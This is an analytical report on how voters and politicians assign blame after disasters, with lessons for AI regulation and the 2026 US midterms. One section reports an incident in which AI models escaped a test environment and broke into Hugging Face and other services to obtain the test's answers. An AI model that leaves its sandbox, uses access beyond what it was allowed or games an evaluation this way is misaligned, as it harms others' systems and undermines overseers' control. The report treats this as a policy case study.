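| Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan, 2011 | The operator, TEPCO, then the regulator and the government | The state took control of TEPCO | Parliament abolished the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | The prime minister resigned in 2011; the governing party lost office in 2012 | A more independent regulator and stricter standards |
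| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Boeing, then the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The chief executive lost the job; Boeing paid $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge | The FAA survived, with less influence abroad | President Trump lost in 2020, mainly over other issues | A 2020 law that tightened the FAA's control of safety checks by Boeing's own staff |

Three of the chief executives or heads of government most exposed to these disasters lost their jobs within about a year, but most of the companies stayed in business. Hardly any senior executives went to prison. A Japanese court acquitted three former TEPCO executives, and an American jury acquitted the only Boeing employee charged over the crashes.

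The incumbent party lost a national election after each of the four disasters, but only the banking crisis is a plausible main cause of the defeat. It reached voters everywhere through lost jobs, savings and homes. In Ireland, where the state guaranteed the banks' debts and then needed an international rescue, the main governing party fell from about 42 per cent of the vote in 2007 to about 17 per cent in 2011. The oil spill and the crashes did terrible harm, but to far fewer people, and neither was a leading issue in the next election.

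Japan's 2012 election result is hard to explain as punishment for bad regulation. The Democratic Party of Japan was in office when the tsunami hit the Fukushima plant, but it had governed for only 18 months. The Liberal Democrats had been in power for most of the decades in which the country built its reactors and set up the system for regulating them. They won the election easily, though they were friendlier to nuclear power than their main rivals. Voters may have punished the Democratic Party for handling the emergency or the economy badly, or simply for being in office.

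During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP's well leaked for 87 days, and the government depended on BP's equipment and engineers to close it. President Obama insisted that his administration was in charge, which made every failed attempt to seal the well partly his failure. An AI incident could create the same problem, because the developer may be the only body that understands the model well enough to fix it. The government could then be blamed for the company's delays if it took charge, but would look passive if it left the work to the company.

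The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the closest parallel to a failure of commercial AI, because software caused much of the harm. When a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the software repeatedly pushed it down, and many pilots did not know the system existed. The first crash killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018, but airlines kept flying the plane. The second killed 157 people in Ethiopia less than five months later, and its similarity to the first suggested that the aircraft was at fault, rather than bad luck or a pilot's mistake. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did, which made the FAA look slow by showing what a more cautious regulator would do.

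### When the disaster happens abroad

Fukushima also changed politics in Germany. The Christian Democrats (CDU) had led the state of Baden-Württemberg since 1953, and the CDU-led federal government had recently decided to keep Germany's nuclear plants open for longer. On 27 March 2011, 16 days after the accident, the CDU lost the state to the Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD), and a Green politician went on to lead a German state for the first time. *Green governments* (Potrafke and Wüthrich 2020) compares polls from before and after the accident.

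| Per cent of the vote | CDU | FDP | SPD | Greens | Lead of the governing parties (CDU and FDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll, 10–12 March | 42 | 6 | 22 | 21 | +5 |
| Poll, 14–17 March | 39 | 5.5 | 22 | 24 | −1.5 |
| Election, 27 March | 39 | 5.3 | 23.1 | 24.2 | −3 |

The Greens won 24.2 per cent, more than double their 11.7 per cent in 2006, but about three-quarters of that gain had come before the accident. Many voters were angry about an expensive plan to rebuild Stuttgart's main station. The state's prime minister, Stefan Mappus, was also unpopular, and lost credibility by dropping his strongly pro-nuclear position after Fukushima. Potrafke and Wüthrich conclude that the disaster tipped a close election. A three-point change between two polls could be chance, but later polls and the election result were in line with the second poll.

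The Greens drew 87,000 former CDU voters and 61,000 former FDP voters from the governing parties, according to an election-day survey cited by OSW (2011), a Polish research centre. Turnout rose by nearly 13 points to 66.2 per cent, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* (2011). The accident hardly changed the results in other German states that year, so a foreign disaster was apparently not enough to change an election's outcome without a close race and a leader identified with the technology.

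Chancellor Angela Merkel reacted quickly, suspending the extension of the plants' working lives on 15 March. Her government later decided to close them all by 2022. Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, studied whether this saved her party votes. On a scale from −5 (close all plants at once) to +5 (build more), the average supporter of her party moved from +1.46 in mid-2010 to −1.34 just after the accident. If the party had not moved too, many supporters would have been closer to its opponents.

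Merkel's reversal on nuclear power won over few voters outside her party. In May 2011, about 60 per cent of her party's supporters found it credible, against about 12 per cent of the opposition's. Using a simulation, Meyer and Schoen estimated that if she had kept the old policy, 9 to 14 per cent of her party's supporters would have left, costing it one or two points of the national vote. They assumed that the opposition would not have campaigned harder on nuclear power, so the loss could have been larger. A government that has promoted AI may likewise limit its losses by changing course after an incident, without gaining new supporters.

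The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had similar effects abroad. Koenig's *The Political Fallout of Chernobyl* compared 301 West German counties over 11 elections and found that the explicitly anti-nuclear party gained more in places close to a nuclear plant. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that the Green vote in Sweden's 1988 election rose more in municipalities where more fallout had landed. But *How nuclear power hurts the Greens* reports that opening a nuclear plant lowered the Green vote, probably because people nearby gained jobs and income from it. Towns that depend on AI companies may also be reluctant to turn against them.

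AI incidents could cross borders more easily than nuclear accidents, because hospitals and banks in many countries use the same few models. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germans had to decide whether their own reactors could fail like Japan's, but a German hospital may run the same AI model that failed in Japan. Germany's Greens had also opposed nuclear power for decades, so angry voters knew which party to support. In most countries, no large party has a similar reputation on AI.

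### Why regulators fear a visible mistake

Regulators do not face voters directly either, but one kind of mistake can ruin their reputation. Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argued that its power rests on its reputation. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he said that the public respects the agency because people believe it has kept them safe.

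*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models how such a regulator decides when to approve a drug. The harm the regulator observes in tests up to time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the drug's true danger, z is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. The regulator can estimate the danger as X(t)/t, with a standard error of σ/√t. A test that lasts four times as long therefore halves the error, but the regulator learns less from each extra month than from the month before. Waiting also has value because approval is hard to reverse without embarrassment.

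Suppose that approving a drug would gain the agency 10 points of reputation, and that harm from the drug would lose it either 4 or 14 points, with equal probability. The expected loss is 9 points, so approving now gains 1 point on average. If the agency could learn the true danger through a delay that lost it 1 point, it would approve the drug only if the harm were the smaller one. Waiting would then gain 2 points on average (half of 6, minus 1), so the agency should wait, even though the drug already looks worth approving. If patients protest and the delay loses the agency 3 points, waiting gains nothing on average and the agency should approve now.

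Agencies are usually blamed much less for delay than for harm. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Carpenter's book on the FDA, points out that everyone can see when an agency has approved a harmful product, but few people notice when it holds back a good one. People injured by a drug can sue and give interviews, while those who die waiting for a useful drug to be approved seldom know that it would have saved them.

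Organised patients can draw attention to delays in drug approval. In the 1980s, people with AIDS demanded faster access to experimental drugs, and the FDA created new routes to approve them, as a former FDA official recounts in Asterisk. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors and patients may also criticise the FDA when it misses a deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA decisions clustered just before the deadline.

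Public confidence in a regulator can fall after a safety failure. In 2000, 61 per cent of Americans thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the agency had reacted slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, only 36 per cent did.

A regulator can sometimes earn credit for a disaster that did not happen. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. Americans could see what Kelsey had prevented because Europeans had taken the drug. A Senate subcommittee also helped publicize the story by leaking it to the *Washington Post* while a bill to strengthen the FDA was stuck in Congress. The bill passed within months.

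### Reform by abolition

After three of the four disasters, politicians abolished or split up a regulator. The American and Japanese regulators had obvious conflicts of interest. The Minerals Management Service collected revenue from the oil drilling it inspected, Japan's nuclear agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from banks that could choose a different supervisor. Britain also broke up its Financial Services Authority after the banking crisis, although that agency's main fault was weak supervision.

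Abolishing an agency gives politicians a quick and visible response, but someone still has to do the agency's work. The American government gave the work of the Minerals Management Service, which included inspecting oil rigs, to new bodies with many of the same staff. Most of the first employees of Japan's new nuclear authority came from the old one. The change can still matter, because the new bodies separated safety regulation from promoting the industry or collecting revenue from it. Replacing an agency can also make it harder for voters to tell who was responsible for the original failure.

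The FAA had let Boeing's employees carry out much of its safety work, and the FDA takes fees from the companies whose drugs it reviews, yet both agencies survived their scandals. Airlines and drug companies need approvals from them every week, so closing either one would have disrupted whole industries. A regulator is easier to close when nobody depends on its work.

### Bodies that test AI but cannot forbid it

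Most government bodies that examine frontier AI models cannot block a release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing combined with the power to block a product, and argue that each part strengthens the other. A drug company tests carefully because the regulator will read the results, and it behaves well because it will need approval for its next drug too. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where large companies can treat fines as a routine expense.

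A testing body without a veto cannot make the mistake the FDA fears most, which is approving a harmful product. It also cannot annoy companies or customers by holding back a useful one. The blame it faces after a disaster depends on what it found and whether it told anyone. If it warned that a model could help criminals attack hospitals and the developer released the model anyway, the body has a good defence, provided it can publish the warning. If it tested the model and found nothing, people may treat the test as an approval, particularly if the developer advertised the test.

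A body that tests AI systems by agreement has a reason for caution that Carpenter's model does not include, because a developer that dislikes its reports can stop cooperating. The tester may therefore want to please the companies, whereas the FDA's power makes companies want to please the agency. After an incident, that relationship would look much like the conflict of interest that helped to bring down the Minerals Management Service.

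An agency can earn a strong reputation without a veto. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. People trust its findings largely because it is independent of the FAA and publishes its reasons. Nobody expects it to have prevented a crash, because its work on that crash starts afterward. People could expect a body that tests AI models before release to have prevented an incident.

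The distinction between testing a model and forbidding it may also be less firm than the law suggests. According to a 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US government used export controls to keep Anthropic's Claude Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI delayed a model after a reported request from the White House. Nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe. Officials who hold a model back and then let it return have in effect approved it. If it later causes a disaster, they will be as open to blame as the FDA was over Vioxx, and they will have no published standards to show that they decided carefully.

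A formal veto would also be hard to set up. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can identify each drug, knows most of the ways it could hurt people, and can see who is testing it. A frontier model may change after release, other companies build products on it, and nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong. An AI regulator with a veto would therefore probably approve some dangerous models by mistake, and the public would know the regulator was responsible.

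Whether a disaster strengthens or destroys an agency seems to depend partly on the powers it had beforehand. In 1937, an untested medicine killed more than 100 Americans. The FDA had been asking for the power to approve drugs, and it worked hard to recover the remaining bottles. Congress gave it that power the next year. The Minerals Management Service already had the power to stop unsafe drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the government broke it up afterward. After a serious AI incident, a testing body that had published its warnings and asked for the power to block models would be closer to the FDA's position in 1937. The EU's AI Office can now restrict a model, so it would have to explain why it did not.

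## What did the AI incident and the US elections of 2026 show?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Fifteen weeks later, on 3 November, Americans elected a new Congress. The incident was a failure in the developer's own testing, and that kind of failure should hurt an incumbent least.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, an autonomous AI system had entered part of its internal network over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and data it offers to the public, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

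Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had been taking an internal test of hacking skills. They got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. Its security team noticed the activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also entered accounts on four other services and that it had deactivated the prototype.

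Under the OECD's definition, this was an AI incident because the models compromised other people's systems, but it was probably not a serious one. It killed nobody, and neither company reported damage to critical infrastructure.

OpenAI did not deny its part or blame anyone else. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI emphasised the models' behaviour, calling them "hyperfocused" on the test, but the remedies it listed were changes to its own controls and monitoring. For five days, nobody outside OpenAI could have blamed the right company, because the victim did not know who had attacked it.

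Hugging Face did not publicly accuse OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But he used the incident to argue that no company working in secret would make AI safe, a view that suits a business built on sharing models openly. Security researchers and executives pressed OpenAI to explain more, according to Fortune (2026), which contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it.

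Several senators took up the incident in September, after the *New York Times* had published new details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called it a "stunning failure" in a letter that his office published in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). He cited reports that OpenAI had restricted an independent audit, and accused the company of putting performance and profit ahead of public safety. The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour.

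A third senator, Democrat Chris Van Hollen, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Hawley had an obvious reason to pursue the company, since his own party held the White House. The two Democrats could have made more of the administration's reliance on voluntary testing, but they also directed their demands at OpenAI. A letter to a company will focus on the company, so this does not prove that they thought the government blameless. Blumenthal implied that the law was too weak when he called for mandatory audits, but Congress shares the blame for that. Voters following the story would have heard both parties criticise the same company, which most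 of the Britons in YouGov's poll also criticised.

### Opinion after the incident

The fullest American survey after the incident came from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

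Only 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, but the Democrats gained little from this. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. The gap between the parties is well within sampling error, so voters angry about the break-in had no obvious party to switch to.

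Most of this unease existed before the incident. In late January, 60 per cent of registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and 63 per cent doubted the federal government's ability to regulate it properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. The rise from 60 to 64 per cent in those who thought AI was moving too quickly could easily come from chance or from differences between the polls, since Fox asked registered voters about the use of AI and AP-NORC asked all adults about its development.

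Even a real rise would be hard to attribute to the break-in, because other events could also have contributed. On 8 September, for example, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety.

CBS News polls also found distrust before the incident and unease after it. In May, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure people use AI appropriately, CBS News reported. In the same month's poll, 78 per cent thought AI companies were trying to use AI to give themselves more power, according to the full results (CBS News, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that by mid-September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. OpenAI's models had just acted on their own, but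 a single poll cannot show whether that caused the worry.

Message tests give a better idea of how the incident could affect opinion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and in August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they listen.

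The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of before their session. Participants stopped treating future risks as implausible, and many were horrified.

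The comparison is suggestive at best. The rounds took place on different dates, and Engagious changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious was also looking for an effective argument for safety rules, and focus groups are not representative samples.

In the first round, however, participants already supported six specific measures, such as federal tests of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident therefore did not have to change their minds about policy. This fits Culpepper and Lee's idea of latent opinion, but the anger that turns such opinion into pressure on politicians depends on people hearing the story, and most of these participants had not heard it three to four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

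### What voters said had moved them

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with the biggest majority in half a century, according to Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) in *The Receipts*. Their poll of 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator Research found that the cost of living was the strongest motive. Healthcare, corruption, immigration, the war with Iran and a desire for change also mattered.

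Other surveys found much the same. NBC's exit polls showed that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on it (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026). The Associated Press found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most.

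AI came last in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that only 1 per cent of respondents named AI as what drove their vote, Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In May, two months before the incident, 1 per cent of likely voters in competitive districts had chosen AI as the top priority for Congress in Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). The polls had different questions and respondents, so they do not prove that nothing changed, but they give no sign that the incident made AI a leading issue.

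When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers (the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Data centers seemed to matter far more than AI in the exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. The side against data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026), published by Ballotpedia.

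### Why the answers differ

These results measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Cygnal asked about AI in general, while the exit polls and ballots were about buildings that people associate with noise, water use and higher electricity bills. The pollsters also gave people different kinds of choices.

| Source | What people had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal's post-election poll, in Mills | What drove their vote | 1 per cent said AI |
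| Exit polls, in CBS News | How much data centers affected their vote | Over half called them a major factor |
| Exit polls, in CBS News | Whether they would accept a data center in their community | Large majorities were opposed |
| Local ballots, in Bonatesta | Whether to limit data centers in their own area | The side in favour of limits won 40 of 41 contests |

Cygnal's question, like YouGov's question about blame, recorded only first choices, while the exit polls let people rate data centers separately from other issues. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters name prices as their main reason, 37 name the president and 3 name data centers. If 55 of the 100 also call data centers a major factor, then 52 of those 55 had a more important reason for their vote. Many of them would have voted the same way even if nobody had planned any data centers.

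An October NBC News poll asked directly about data centers but allowed only one answer. Its result was like Cygnal's, with 3 per cent of voters naming AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Christian Britschgi argues in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) that this understates the issue. He points out that voters object to data centers mainly because they fear higher electricity prices, and that the cost of living topped the same poll. He may be right that the two concerns overlap, but anger about prices could also be leading people to blame data centers.

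Britschgi also thinks voters punished Trump, perhaps the only national politician to praise data centers, and his party. The CBS exit polls support this only weakly. Most people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic, but large majorities opposed one and Democrats won easily. If 54 per cent of all voters chose Democrats, then 54 per cent of the opponents would have done so even if the issue had made no difference. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, and they mostly voted Republican anyway.

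A poll for Climate Power, a group that campaigns on climate change, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Democrats led on almost every issue in NBC's exit polls, so this advantage may partly reflect their general popularity.

Voters could choose a party based on data centers only where the candidates differed on them. Democrats who took a hard line against data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia that Republicans had held for years, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost in Texas, had also become more sceptical of data centers before the election, as had Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor who was re-elected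 in Pennsylvania. Where such shifts narrowed the difference between candidates, opponents of data centers had less reason to prefer one over the other on this issue.

This may explain why Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, which Britschgi reports as evidence against his own argument. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult races were more likely to try the message.

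The AI industry's political spending is also hard to interpret. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups that spent heavily to support the industry struggled to turn their money into victories. But one of the largest, Leading the Future, had backed candidates from both parties, so its results do not show whether voters were rejecting the industry or a party.

### Why local ballots went so heavily one way

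A local ballot measure avoids most of these complications because voters answer one question about their own area. On 3 November, voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The approved measures included five complete bans and 12 partial ones, according to Bonatesta. The only exception to this pattern was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of certain developments, including data centers.

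The places that voted were not typical, because opponents of data centers had put most of the questions on the ballot. In September, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 measures for the year, of which 31 came from citizens' petitions and 20 were in Ohio. People collect signatures where a project has already angered many of their neighbours. A town that welcomed a data center would seldom hold a vote, so 40 victories in 41 contests do not mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

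Voters were also rejecting data centers before the break-in became public. In April, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring voter approval for large tax-funded development schemes of the kind data centers use (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). In June, more than 86 per cent in Monterey Park, California, voted for a permanent ban (Inside Towers, *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*). By mid-November, voters had decided 47 such measures in 2026, and 46 went against data centers (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

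Some opposition to data centers may still have drawn on fears about AI itself. At the post-election discussion that Mills reports, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily argued that general anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers. Andrew Mamo, who had advised Democratic campaigns, said of voters, "They weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI."

Persily also saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that restricted data centers. This fits the idea that people divide less by party when judging an industry than when judging a president. It also fits California's 2006 vote for flood control, in which people backed prevention when asked about it directly on the ballot.

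A voter in Ohio who feared rogue AI could vote against a local data center. However, this would not have made another break-in like the one at Hugging Face any less likely, because a town cannot decide how OpenAI tests its models.

### Looking for the incident in the results

Researchers cannot tell from the election results how many votes the break-in changed. After a flood, they can compare the counties that were hit with those that stayed dry, but OpenAI's disclosure reached the whole country on the same day and left no comparison group.

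Comparing polls taken before and after the disclosure is the next best method, but the polls are too imprecise to detect a modest effect. Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026), which covered 1,500 people on 6 and 7 August, put the Democrats ahead by 49 to 42 per cent, a lead one point larger than in July. The margin of error on a lead of that size is about 5 points. If the July sample was similar, the margin on the change is about 7 points. These results are therefore consistent with the incident having reduced Republican support by a few points or having had no effect.

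The poll's breakdown by income suggests a different cause. Likely voters earning less than $50,000 moved 11 points away from the Republicans, while those earning more than $100,000 moved 7 points towards them. Results for smaller groups are noisier, but a split by income is easier to explain with household finances than with a break-in at an AI company.

Many people had also decided how to vote before they could have heard of the incident. In a Pew Research Center survey from 6 to 12 July, 42 per cent of voters saw their vote as a vote against Trump, about twice as many as saw it as a vote for him. High prices and Trump's unpopularity would have produced large Democratic gains even if AI had played no part.

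The election also can't show whether voters blame governments blindly. The break-in hurt hardly anyone and gave voters little evidence about their government's competence, so it should have changed few votes whether they assign blame blindly or carefully.

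## Does blame lead politicians to regulate before an incident or only after it?

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026 for reasons that had little to do with the break-in at Hugging Face. A politician studying those results would see that voters had hardly punished the party for leaving AI companies to test their own models. Fear of blame gives politicians a reason to regulate early only if a worse incident seems possible and would lose them more votes than the rule itself.

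### What prevention is worth in votes

Take an incumbent who cares only about votes and is considering a rule, such as compulsory testing of new AI models. Passing it costs c percentage points of the vote, perhaps because it offends donors or delays products that people want. Without the rule, a serious AI incident happens before the next election with probability p and costs the incumbent B points. With it, the probability is q and the loss is B'. The expected loss is pB without the rule and c + qB' with it, so regulating pays if

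c < pB − qB'.

Suppose a rule cuts the probability of an incident from p = 0.10 to q = 0.06. An incident would lose the incumbent 4 points without the rule and 3 with it, because voters give some credit for having tried. The rule then reduces the expected loss from 0.40 points to 0.18, so a politician would give up at most 0.22 points to pass a rule that cuts the risk by two-fifths. Of that, 0.16 comes from making an incident less likely and 0.06 from softening the blame if one happens. Harm to victims enters this calculation only through its effect on votes.

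Small changes in who gets the blame make a large difference to the result.

| Situation | B | B' | Most the politician would pay, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 4 | 3 | 0.22 |
| The developer absorbs nine-tenths of the blame | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.022 |
| The rule makes the government more clearly responsible | 4 | 6 | 0.04 |
| The government can win back half its loss by regulating afterwards | 2 | 3 | 0.02 |
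| The opposition can point to a bill the government blocked | 6 | 3 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the politician would give up only about one vote in 4,500. That row is the most likely case for a failure in a developer's own testing, because most people blame the company first.

In the third row, the government has given an agency the power to stop a release, so voters can ask why the agency did not use it. If B' rose to 7, the politician would refuse the rule even if it cost nothing, because the added blame would outweigh the reduction in risk.

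Disaster research suggests that voters reward a visible response, and the fourth row shows how this affects the incentive to regulate early. A government without a rule can promise one after the incident and recover two of the four points it lost. A government that already has the rule has less to promise, so it still loses three. Waiting therefore does the politician almost no harm, although it leaves the public at higher risk.

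The formula assumes a politician who cares only about winning elections. One who also wants to avoid deaths would give up more to pass the rule. But the formula shows how weak the electoral reason to regulate before an incident can be, even when the rule works and voters put some blame on the government.

### Why voters might keep politicians who neglect prevention

The formula takes voters' reactions as given, whereas Gailmard and Patty (2019) tried to explain them in *Preventing Prevention*. In their formal model, voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. These voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

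Voters' suspicion of corruption can deter honest politicians from proposing safety programmes before an incident. Suppose that 80 per cent of politicians are honest and the rest want to enrich their friends. Honest politicians propose a costly safety programme 30 per cent of the time, and dishonest ones 90 per cent of the time, because their friends get the contracts. When voters see a proposal, the probability that the proposer is honest falls from 80 per cent to 0.24 / 0.42, or about 57 per cent. A challenger is still 80 per cent likely to be honest, so voters prefer the challenger. Honest incumbents who foresee this stop proposing the programmes, which makes voters even more suspicious of the remaining proposals.

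Survey evidence from Gilens and colleagues counts against the prediction that voters punish prevention. They found strong support for candidates who pursue it, even in the groups most opposed. But the candidates described in a survey have no donors, and Gailmard and Patty's argument applies best to a real politician who has donors and whose testing rule happens to suit a large AI company.

Voters may also push politicians towards the wrong kind of prevention. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. Voters can see measures against a single tactic, such as airport screening, but not measures that work against every tactic, such as police infiltration of a group. Terrorists can switch to another tactic when one becomes harder. If the government's priorities differ from the voters', it spends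 more on visible measures than is best for voters, and the problem grows with the number of tactics available.

The argument applies most easily to criminals who misuse AI. A ban on one dangerous model is easy to announce, but its users can switch to another, including models that anyone can download. Hiring people to watch for misuse across many models would probably do more good but attract less attention. The argument applies less well to a failure in a developer's own testing, because a model can escape from a test without anyone looking for precautions the government neglected.

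Electoral pressure can do harm even when politicians and voters want the same thing. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, a voter and a minority community that all want to prevent attacks and have the same information. When the voter cares more about terrorism, the government steps up the prevention measures it controls directly. The community then cooperates less, and security may fall.

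Governments similarly depend on AI developers, because the developers know most about their own models. Only OpenAI could say whose system had broken into Hugging Face. If politicians respond to voters' anger by giving the harshest punishment to the company that confesses, the next company may keep quiet. A duty to report would reduce this danger if concealing an incident carried a heavier penalty than causing one.

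### What an incident changes

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly forces a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined it more narrowly as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and the public and officials must learn of the event at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event changes policy more easily when organised groups are ready to use it.

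The Hugging Face break-in met most of these conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could happen. But the harm fell on one company, which did not campaign for regulation, and weeks later most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the break-in. Slow job losses from AI would fail the first condition.

A focusing event rarely gives politicians time to write a law from nothing. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described policy specialists who keep solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s but did not pass the Oil Pollution Act until 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

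The bills that appeared after the break-in also had a history.

| Measure | Origin | Connection with the July break-in | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Draft from early June | One of its six sponsors cited it | Not passed; one sponsor has published a stricter version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July | Both sponsors' announcement cited it | Not passed |
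| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Existing bill | The sponsors cited "rogue AI agent swarms" in September | Not passed |
| Senate talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | A bill from the previous Congress | A researcher's resignation was the main prompt | At a standstill since late September |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills from early 2025 | Both were before the legislature already | Signed in September |
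| White House accord with AI companies | Discussions that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg began | Followed the industry's September warnings | Nonbinding; first deadlines set |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline from November | Two of its three sponsors cited recent incidents | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act both appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified its models. The FRONTIER Act came from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft whose release ArcaMax reported in June. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned the break-in. She argued that such incidents should not be kept secret, which fits the bill's requirement that companies report them.

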